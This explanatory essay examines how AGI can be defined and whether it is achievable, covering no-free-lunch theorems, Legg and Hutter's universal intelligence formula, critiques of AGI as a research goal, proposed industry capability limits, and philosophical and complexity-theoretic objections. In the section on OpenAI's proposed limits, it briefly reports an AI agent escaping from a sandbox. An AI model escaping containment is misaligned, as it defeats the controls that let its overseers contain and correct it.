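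Learning algorithms nevertheless work in practice, for example in the machines post offices use to read handwritten addresses. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that every possible problem is equally likely, and then you can't learn anything about the future from past experience. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under this assumption, even if the sky had been blue every day for a thousand years, it would be just as likely to be green as blue tomorrow.

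Nearly all of the problems in an average over all possible problems are random noise, with no pattern to learn. Randomness can be measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A million 1s in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses has high complexity because generally no program much shorter than the record can produce it. Most strings of 0s and 1s are like the coin-toss record, and at most one in 512 can be produced by a program even ten bits shorter than the string.

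The problems people care about have patterns, some of which they share. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into images, then gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks fitted the true answers better than random ones, although the tables looked nothing like photographs. The team also found that GPT-3, an early large language model, gave higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones. Untrained language models with random settings did the same.

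This result also weakens another of Goldfeder and colleagues' arguments, that a system which spreads a fixed amount of energy over endlessly many tasks will have almost none for each. That would be right if the tasks had nothing in common, but when tasks share structure, some of the work put into one helps with the next.

None of this guarantees that one system can learn everything people do. Lattimore and Hutter call their basic result "extremely weak" because it proves only that some method beats guessing by some amount when simple problems count for more. They have a stronger result for a method that always picks the simplest rule consistent with the examples, but no computer can fully carry out that method, and it still needs well-chosen examples. For example, if the right answer changes halfway through a list and the method has seen only the first half, it will get the whole second half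 wrong. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner needs some assumptions about the world, but not that it needs different ones for chess, tax law and biology.

### An exact definition that no one can compute

If an equal average over all problems is misleading, an obvious remedy is to give simple problems more weight. Shane Legg, who had suggested the word "general" in AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter built a definition of intelligence on this idea, which Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, state in one line:

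Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- **π** is the agent, the person or machine whose intelligence the formula measures.
- **μ** is an environment, which can be any game, puzzle or situation that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
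- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game of guessing how many heads will come up in two coin tosses. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. A cleverer player keeps count and changes strategy if the coins turn out to be biased. The formula multiplies the player's average reward in that game by the game's weight, and does the same for every other possible environment. An environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one billionth.

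Some of the results are sensible. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it does superbly in one fairly complicated environment and badly in the rest, including extremely simple ones. A basic program that just keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed would score higher, because it can learn easy patterns almost anywhere.

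But nobody can calculate the score. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, you would have to try all the shorter ones, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that this "halting problem" makes Kolmogorov complexity, and so universal intelligence, incomputable. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is incomputable for the same reason. The scores also depend on which programming language you use to measure program length, and changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for very capable agents, but they admit they have no elegant solution.

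Legg and Hutter defend the definition by comparing it with randomness. Mathematicians have an exact definition of a random sequence, but they can't check a sequence for every possible pattern, so they run a finite number of tests. If they redefined "random" as "passes these tests", somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed. Similarly, Legg and Hutter would keep the ideal definition and look for better ways to test for it, for example by testing an agent in a large random sample of environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* suggests giving more weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly, which avoids the incomputable part. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also treats the original formula as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

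Even if the formula could be approximated perfectly, it wouldn't be a research target, because it sets no passing score. Legg and Hutter don't know what a human would score and suggest that it might not be very high, since so much of the brain is devoted to processing input from our particular senses. The formula does show that "general intelligence" can be given a precise meaning. But companies mean something else when they say they are building AGI, and no engineer could use the formula to decide what to work on next.

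### Six traps in aiming at AGI

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 others argue that a goal can be coherent and still be a bad one to organise research around. They describe six "traps" that make it hard for researchers to choose good goals, and say that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

They call one trap the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same term and assume that they share a goal. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump at the White House to expect AGI within his term. In an interview published as Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Margaret Mitchell, another of the 16, wondered what people who heard this thought he was talking about. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is an even better example, as the two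 companies spent seven years revising what AGI would trigger under it.

Vague goals also encourage bad science. If researchers haven't said exactly what they are looking for, almost any result can seem to confirm that they have found it. The paper cites a study that presented a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without establishing that this ability had anything to do with what people mean by the word. It also criticizes researchers for often exploring freely and then writing up the results as though they had tested a prediction. Blili-Hamelin acknowledged in the interview that all of these problems exist independently of AGI, but he claimed that a vague term makes them much worse. That is plausible, but the paper supports it with examples rather than a comparison between AGI research and the rest of the field.

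Another mistake is to treat a choice of values as a technical matter. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's formula, which they call objective and free of human bias. But the formula counts success in every computable environment and gives the simple ones the most weight, and choosing to do that is also a decision about what is worth being good at. A nurse and a codebreaker could reasonably object to that decision for different reasons.

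The "goal lottery" means adopting a goal because of luck or incentives rather than merit. OpenAI's charter measures intelligence by economically valuable work, which suits a company that sells software to employers. Researchers also pursue top scores on popular benchmarks because high scores bring money and reputation, even when they predict little about how a system will perform in use. The paper gives the example of neural networks, which were out of favour for decades while the industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that follow handwritten rules. This example supports the paper's case for variety but fits less well with its case against AGI, since today's general systems are built on neural networks.

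Developers build up what the paper calls "generality debt" when they put off decisions because their tool is supposed to be good for anything. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. If a company advertises a system as able to do any task in any setting, engineers have no specific conditions to test it under, and nobody can say what would count as a failure. The paper lists eight things AI researchers mean by "general", including the variety of tasks, the variety of data, and success on material the system didn't see in training. It notes that most papers don't specify which one.

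The remaining trap, "normalized exclusion", is about who gets to choose the goal. The paper's best-known example is image software from large companies that labelled Black people as gorillas, a failure that still hadn't been properly fixed eight years after it came to light. That software was narrow AI, so the example shows that leaving people out does harm, but not that AGI is to blame. The argument about money applies more directly to AGI. Training the largest models requires computing power that even top universities don't have, so a field that takes AGI as its goal leaves the decisions to a few companies. Mitchell gave another example from her time at a company that made technology for people with disabilities, where the goal was to assist people and had nothing to do with AGI.

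The paper makes three recommendations:

- **Be specific.** Researchers should say exactly which scientific, engineering or social goal they are pursuing.
- **Pursue many goals.** The field should have a variety of goals and methods and should share computing power more evenly among them.
- **Include more people.** Users, experts from other fields, the workers who label data and the people whom a system affects should all help to choose the goals.

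Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors think that a better definition of AGI would still fall short, though they concede that some attempts are thoughtful and that they can't rule out one that works. They argue that people are attracted to AGI as a single grand vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that people will keep expecting more from the words "general" and "intelligence" than any definition contains. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

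Benefiting people is an excellent purpose but a much vaguer goal than AGI. People disagree about what benefits them even more than about what counts as intelligent. The paper's answer is that there are established ways to test whether a particular technology helps its users, such as patients. That's true, but these methods work because someone has first chosen a particular technology and group of people.

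### How far a vague goal can take you

In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defended vague goals by comparing the pursuit of AGI to a long drive. Someone driving from New York to California can set off in the right direction before knowing the exact address, because the address makes no difference to the first day's route.

Nearly every definition of AGI requires better reasoning, better memory and fewer invented facts, so a laboratory can work on those without choosing one. The choice matters when the definitions call for different work. A company that wants a machine to do most paid jobs will eventually need robots, while one that follows Chollet's definition needs a system that learns from very few examples and could ignore robots.

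The comparison also assumes that everybody knows the right direction. LeCun thinks the industry is going in the wrong one, because the real world is far more complicated than text and models that learn mainly from text will never reach human-level intelligence. Wang raises the same worry by warning that different aims usually need different approaches. If either is right, a lot of early progress could be in the wrong direction, and a vague goal would make the mistake harder to notice.

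Results are the more convincing defence of general intelligence as a research target. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers once used different hand-designed methods for each kind of problem, such as recognising objects in pictures or analysing text. Neural networks replaced those methods, and a single design, the transformer, can now handle all the tasks Goldblum and colleagues list. Large language models are transformers. OpenAI's models made large gains in mathematics and reasoning between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and an internal version of GPT-6 Astra later solved specific open problems in mathematics.

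So the pursuit of a badly defined goal has produced well-defined achievements, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the goal only misdirects research. But specific targets within the general programme probably deserve a good share of the credit, so these achievements don't show that the vagueness helped. For example, companies train their models heavily on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, which makes each answer an exact test of success.

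AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a similar case. Hassabis founded the company to build AGI, and that ambition helped to attract the people and money for the work on AlphaFold, which won him a share of a Nobel Prize. But AlphaFold is narrow, and its developers measured their success against an unusually clear target unrelated to AGI, a regular competition in which judges compare predicted shapes with ones that laboratories have measured but not yet published. This supports the paper's advice to be specific, but it also suggests that researchers can follow the advice without giving up AGI as a distant aim.

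Good results address the other traps, but not the ones about values and exclusion. Even many mathematical proofs would not be evidence that anybody asked disabled users what they needed, or that the money wouldn't have done more good elsewhere.

### How the developers treat the goal

Google DeepMind treats AGI as a definite threshold it hasn't yet crossed. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Later that year, at Google's developer conference, he said AGI was possible within five years, The Decoder reports. These remarks are compatible if he expects very fast progress, and in both he assumes there is a particular point to reach.

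Meta has not always called its goal AGI. LeCun, while he was still at Meta, told a conference in Paris that "we don't like the term AGI" and that Meta called its aim Advanced Machine Intelligence. He said such a system must learn from its senses how the physical world works, keep a consistent memory, and plan a series of actions to achieve an objective. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes part of the talk. Researchers could test these abilities one at a time, which makes this a more specific goal than AGI.

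OpenAI is now asking how far beyond people AI should go. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their basic reason, given in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, is that AI should increase people's power over their own lives and leave them in charge. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control, and they think every leading laboratory should make the same commitment.

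*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes limits that would require a laboratory to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. OpenAI wants the same rules for all laboratories so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. It says it faced "a real competitive cost" in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computer system meant to contain it.

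A limit on capability needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one a week earlier, when he called for industry-wide limits, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. The measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words, the formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / *N* )

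Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first word, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If the model gave every correct word a probability of one in 20, its perplexity is 20, as though it had been choosing each time among 20 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. In practice, the formula uses tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thanked the company for doing so despite the real disadvantage to itself and called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

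Perplexity is in some ways a better research target than AGI, because laboratories can calculate it on an agreed text and it gives steady feedback during training. It is also related to the mathematics of general learning, since a model that predicts data well can be used to compress that data, and Kolmogorov complexity measures compressibility.

But OpenAI's limits are supposed to be relative to people, and perplexity is a poor guide to how a model compares with them. People aren't especially good at guessing the next word of a text, so a model could be far better than us at this and still be unable to run a doctor's reception desk. The figure also describes the base model, before the further training and software that turn it into an agent. To set a limit, someone would have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which abilities, which again raises the question of which human abilities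 count. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

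## Arguments that no computer could do it

Even a well-defined goal may be impossible to reach. The usual argument that a computer could do any human intellectual task starts from the brain:

1. The brain does a person's thinking.
2. The brain is a physical system.
3. A computer can calculate the relevant behaviour of physical systems closely enough.
4. So a computer could do any intellectual task that a person can do.

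The argument that a computer could think as humans do is about as old as the field. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, quote a 1963 version by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman. They described AI researchers' working hypothesis that human thinking is information processing in the nervous system, that science would eventually explain it, and that programmers could then make a digital computer do the same.

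The third premise depends on the words "relevant" and "closely enough". No computer can track every atom in a human head, but it probably doesn't need to. Nerve cells are noisy, meaning the same cell responds slightly differently to the same input, and people still think well. An approximation with errors smaller than the brain's own noise should therefore be good enough. The computer also only has to do the task as well as a competent person would, which doesn't require predicting what a particular person will say.

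The critics object to different parts of the argument. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that programmers could write down what the brain does, and thought people need their bodies as well as their brains to think. John Searle accepted that a computer could imitate a brain's behaviour but denied that this would give it a mind. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose rejected the third premise because they thought mathematicians could do something that no computer can. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject it because they think the brain is too complex to model.

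Two more recent papers accept all three premises but argue that general AI being possible does not make it practical. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that nobody could find the right program by learning from human behaviour. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that it would need more electricity than anyone could supply.

### Dreyfus on skills without rules

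In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that intelligent behaviour depends on skill and on a sense of what matters in a situation. He said that people don't exercise a skill by following rules, so no list of rules can capture it. He concluded that a computer can't have the skill because it can only follow rules.

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later used learning to drive as an example. A beginner changes gear at a speed the instructor has specified. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the engine and usually can't say what the rule is. In the same way, a good receptionist knows when a caller is frightened.

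Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his day, which consisted mostly of handwritten rules and broke down outside narrow subjects. But the rules a computer follows don't have to be about the task. A neural network follows exact instructions for arithmetic, with no rules for recognizing fear, yet it can learn from examples to pick out frightened voices. Its engineers may be no more able than the receptionist to explain how it does so.

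Dreyfus recognised that neural networks avoided his main objection. He doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do, since they don't have human bodies or needs. That might be true, but it is a prediction about how well a method will work, and researchers can test it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor also worried that to decide what to do, you have to work out which of the thousands of things you know are relevant, and that in general this takes an impossibly long calculation. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, restates this and other objections in the language of computer science. He points out that Fodor doesn't claim people always solve the problem exactly. If people get by with rough guesses about what is relevant, a computer could too.

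### The Chinese room is about understanding

In Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese answers by following a rule book. Searle uses this example to argue that running a program isn't enough to have a mind. The thoughts in a mind mean something, he reasons, and a program handles symbols purely by their shape, which isn't enough to give them meaning.

The best-known reply is that the person in the room is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The person would then be the whole system, and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. His opponents say there would then be two minds in one head, one of which understands Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this since 1980 without settling it.

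Neither side of the debate over Searle's Chinese room disputes the quality of the room's answers, and the story only works if they are as good as a native speaker's. Somebody could add that a system without real understanding is bound to fail when something unexpected happens. That would be an objection to general AI, but it isn't Searle's argument and would need its own evidence.

### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

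In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on any set of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, there is a true statement about whole numbers that nobody can prove from them. Gödel showed how to construct one, which amounts to "this statement has no proof from these axioms".

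Lucas, a philosopher at Oxford, used Gödel's incompleteness theorem in 1961 to argue that minds aren't machines, and Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in two books. A computer that proves theorems works from some set of axioms, so there is a Gödel statement that it can't prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so can do something that the computer can't. They apply the same reasoning to every other computer.

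The argument from Gödel's theorem is weakest in its claim that a mathematician can see the truth of a statement the computer can't prove. Gödel's proof shows only that the statement is true if the computer's axioms are consistent, and the computer can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that the original statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the axioms are consistent. That may be easy for a short list of axioms in a textbook, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that it would be far harder for whatever enormous set of axioms matched the mathematician's own reasoning. Mathematicians also make mistakes and contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to an inconsistent reasoner.

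*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) uses Gödel's results to derive limits on large language models. But according to the paper, human mathematical reasoning has the same limits if it is also a finite formal system.

Roger Penrose thinks the brain uses some physical process that no ordinary computer can calculate. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that this process involves quantum effects in tiny tubes inside nerve cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such effects would disappear in less than a trillionth of a second, far too quickly to influence a nerve cell, though Hameroff and others disputed his assumptions. Nobody has shown that any physical process, in the brain or elsewhere, is beyond computation.

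### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, argue that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't model the human mind and body accurately enough to reproduce what they do. Engineers would need such a model, they say, because a computer can only run what someone can express mathematically. The mind and body form a complex system that constantly takes in energy, changes its own parts and responds to its surroundings in new ways, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics can't model any such system that accurately.

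Computers can simulate realistic weather, with storms that form and move as real ones do, even though nobody can predict the weather on a particular day next year. Similarly, nobody can write equations that predict a person's life, but a machine that does intellectual work needs something closer to a realistic simulation than to an exact prediction.

The first premise is a bigger problem. Engineers often match what a natural system does without modelling it, as with aircraft that don't flap their wings. Landgrebe and Smith reply that language is different because it comes from the same complex system, and they devote a chapter to arguing that machines would not master it. ChatGPT came out a few months after the book. Today's language models still make mistakes that people wouldn't, but they hold long conversations on almost any subject, and nobody had to write down a model of the human mind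 and body first.

### Learning human behaviour from data

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her colleagues make a more precise argument, aimed at how companies build AI. Her five co-authors include computer scientists and a philosopher. They accept that human thinking may be a kind of computation, but they dispute the claim that AGI is inevitable and coming soon. They say they have proved that making human-like AI from data is "intrinsically computationally intractable".

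"Intractable" means the work grows too fast as the problem gets bigger. Suppose one method needs *n*³ steps for a problem of size *n*, and another needs 2^*n*. For a problem of size 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would take a thousandth of a second with the first method and about 40 trillion years with the second. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in "polynomial time", which means the number of steps is at most some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³.

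The paper imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and has every advantage. Ingenia has perfect data on what people do in different situations, with no errors or gaps, and can use any method of machine learning that exists now or that anyone will ever invent. The task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* that meets this condition:

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(*n*)

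The symbols have these meanings:

- ***s*** is a situation, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones.
- ***A*(*s*)** is what the program does in that situation.
- **B** is the set of all possible behaviours, and **|B|** is how many there are.
- **B_s** is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation.
- **ε(*n*)** is the margin by which the program has to beat chance.

Suppose a caller wants to cancel an appointment, and a receptionist could respond in eight ways, two of them human-like. A program that picks a response at random will be right 25% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to do a little better. The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*, where *n* is the situation's length in digits. With a margin of 1/*n* and situations 1,000 digits long, 25.1% would be enough. Ingenia's method doesn't have to succeed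 every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

There is one restriction. The program can't be longer than some limit, *K*, which represents the memory Ingenia has available.

Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately chose this very low standard. They argue that if Ingenia can't meet it with perfect data, real engineers with messy data from the internet have no hope of reaching anything like human intelligence.

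### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, a common technique for showing that anyone who could solve one problem quickly could also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. You can see as many examples as you like, each a string of *n* zeros and ones labeled 0 or 1. You know that either a fast program of at most a certain length gets every label right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to say which is true.

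Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. You could use it as follows:

1. Give Ingenia's method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as "situations", the labels as "behaviours" and the same limit on program length.
2. Run the method many times and collect the programs it produces.
3. Test each program on new examples and keep the most accurate one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". If it doesn't, answer "chance".

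If a perfect program exists, at least one run of Ingenia's method will almost certainly find a program that beats chance. If no program can beat chance, none that the method produces will pass the test. The procedure therefore gives the right answer with high probability, and it is fast because every step is fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Ingenia's fast method can't exist.

The intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), which solved a problem that had been open for about 30 years. Surprisingly, the hidden rule in his hard cases can be very simple, such as "the label is 1 if an odd number of these digits are 1". Hirahara notes that a rule that fits the examples is easy to find with the method schools teach for solving simultaneous equations. It is hard to tell whether a *short* program could also fit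 them.

This makes the theorem less worrying for engineers, who rarely need the shortest possible program and can often buy more memory. Van Rooij and colleagues also let Ingenia buy more memory, but the method still has to work for whatever limit applies.

### What the proof assumes about P and NP

Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is "NP-hard", meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku, and P is the class of problems that are quick to solve. A fast method for solving an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would make Perfect-vs-Chance intractable, but nobody has proved it.

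The theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption than that. Hirahara's proof and the procedure above both use random choices, so van Rooij and colleagues have to assume that no fast method can solve every problem in NP, even if it can make random choices and occasional errors. In technical terms, they assume that NP is not contained in the class BPP. Guerzhoy points out that arguments of this type rely on such assumptions, which are widely believed but unproven. So "formally prove" in the paper's abstract is too strong.

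The assumption is worth re-examining because a related one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), failed in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. ETH stated that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

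OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Ignoring some smaller factors, the number of steps is about:

2^(constant × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

A second refutation followed in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which credits the discovery to one of the company's AI models. A computer has checked versions of both companies' proofs.

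This doesn't undermine the theorem about Ingenia. Neither Hirahara's proof nor the step from Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning assumes ETH. The new algorithms are faster than would be possible if ETH were true, but they still take far more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open, as Popular AI (2026) also points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

The refutation makes it harder to say *how* intractable Ingenia's problem is. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. If the assumption is right, NP-hardness implies that the resources needed grow faster than any polynomial, but not how much faster. Researchers can no longer use ETH, as they often did, to get a more exact figure.

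In practice, nothing has changed yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the observable universe's about 2^266 atoms.

### Guerzhoy's reply

The main objection to the theorem concerns its data rather than P and NP. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that van Rooij and colleagues change their assumptions about the data partway through. When they introduce the problem, Ingenia's data describe what people do, but in the proof the data can follow any pattern that a computer could generate quickly.

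The procedure above only works if Ingenia's method can learn from the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves call that problem "somewhat unnatural" and say that it has no special connection to human cognition. A method might be excellent at learning human behaviour but unable to learn from these examples. The procedure would then fail, but Ingenia would still have a human-like AI.

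Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out tasks computers can already learn. One is labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train image-recognition software. If you replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof, every step is just as valid, so learning to label the photographs should be intractable. But neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial.

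According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn every pattern. Computer scientists have known that since the 1980s. It is a mistake to conclude from this that no fast method can learn the particular patterns needed for human intellectual tasks. People make a similar mistake with the no-free-lunch theorems.

Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar. A learning method can exploit this structure if its built-in assumptions suit the data, as those of image-recognition networks suit photographs. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular pattern is intractable to learn, and nobody has done either.

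Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that human behaviour is almost as varied as the patterns in the proof. They stress that human thinking is general, and that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. For example, a patient person could compute a cryptographic hash function by hand. These functions scramble text so thoroughly that nobody can predict the result without doing the calculation. If Ingenia's data contained only the original texts and the scrambled results, no known method could learn the connection between them.

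Guerzhoy considers this possibility and isn't convinced. People doing such a calculation write down the intermediate steps, and including those steps in the data would make it much easier to learn. They also usually follow a published procedure, which the data could include too. One can make the problem unlearnable by leaving out exactly the information a learner needs, but can then infer little about people from it.

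This reply seems right, and it removes most of the theorem's force. Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't proved the opposite. Human behaviour might still be intractable to learn for some reason nobody has found.

Language models also provide some evidence against this argument. Predicting the next word of a text that a person wrote is close to Ingenia's task, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the behaviour. Language models do this far better than chance, even when the text so far is thousands of words long. Van Rooij and colleagues say that impressive performance is compatible with their theorem, because today's systems fail when researchers test them more rigorously. They do fail some such tests, but the theorem is supposed to rule out doing even slightly better than chance, and a system that fails occasionally can still do much better than that.

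The theorem only describes what happens as situations get longer, so success at a fixed length couldn't contradict it. For the same reason, the theorem can't show that situations of the length people deal with are too long. Van Rooij and colleagues assume they are, but their proof doesn't specify the length at which situations become too long.

### The argument from energy

Stiefel and Coggan compare the power used by the human brain with that used by the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, less than many light bulbs. The project's supercomputer used about 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million nerve cells, and needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity.

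A human brain has about 100 billion nerve cells, 10,000 times as many as the simulation. Stiefel and Coggan therefore estimate that simulating a whole brain would take 2.7 gigawatts, about the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. They conclude that the brain is 900 million times as efficient as the computer. (Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by the brain's 12 watts gives about 225 million, but this doesn't affect the argument much.) The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so they multiply the two figures to get an efficiency ratio of 27 trillion.

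They then put this into a formula for the power that a superintelligence would need:

E = E_brain × *f* × *G* × *s*

E_brain is a brain's power use, 12 watts, and *f* is the efficiency gap, 27 trillion. *G* is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must exceed, and *s* is how far it must exceed it. Stiefel and Coggan set *s* at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

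| What the machine must do | *G* | *s* | Power needed | Compared with all US generating capacity in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat all of humanity | 8 billion | 3 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts | About 6 trillion times |
| Beat one person | 1 | 3 | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts | About 800 times |
| Match one person | 1 | 1 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts | About 270 times |

The last row follows from the same formula, though it isn't in the paper, and is the closest to AGI. If the figures were right, nobody could run even one AGI on present-day chips.

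The result depends almost entirely on *f*, which measures the computation needed to simulate a brain in biological detail. That is very different from the computation needed to do what a brain does. A chess program on a laptop beats every human player without simulating any nerve cells. Simulating a grandmaster's brain would take vastly more computation and produce a weaker player.

Stiefel and Coggan's comparison is no fairer a measure of intelligence than one that favours the computer, such as the energy used to multiply two long numbers. If a person takes a minute to do this on paper, the brain, at 12 watts, uses 720 joules. A 150-watt laptop that does 100 billion multiplications a second uses about 1.5 billionths of a joule for each one, which makes it nearly 500 billion times as efficient as the brain at this task.

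Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this objection. They agree that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's structure, but they insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out" and that clever programming can't reduce it. They allow that a less detailed imitation might use a thousandth of the energy, which would still be far too much. But they don't show that intelligence needs as much computation as a brain simulation. Much of a nerve cell's activity keeps the cell alive, and evolution had to build brains out of cells whether or not they were the best components.

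Their argument also applies only to present-day chips. They say that superintelligence isn't impossible in principle, and suggest that computers made of organic molecules might be efficient enough. The argument is a good reason not to pursue AGI by simulating a brain molecule by molecule, but none of the leading companies is trying to do that.

### Possible in principle, but when?

Guerzhoy also argues against the view that human-level intelligence is physical but intractable to produce. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced people. If no physical process could do that in a reasonable time, then our existence is an almost unbelievable stroke of luck, unless P equals NP. It is easier to believe that producing human-level intelligence isn't intractable.

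The evolution of human intelligence supports the argument from the brain, but it took about four billion years and a whole planet of organisms. Evolution also didn't use recordings of human behaviour, so its success doesn't show that a company can build general AI by training a network on text. Nor does it show how much data, how much computing power or how many new ideas an engineer would need.

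Other technologies show how long it can take to make something practical once people know it is possible. Anyone who had seen a bird knew that something heavier than air could fly, but people tried for centuries before the Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in 1903. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how nuclear fusion powers the Sun, but there is still no commercial fusion power station.

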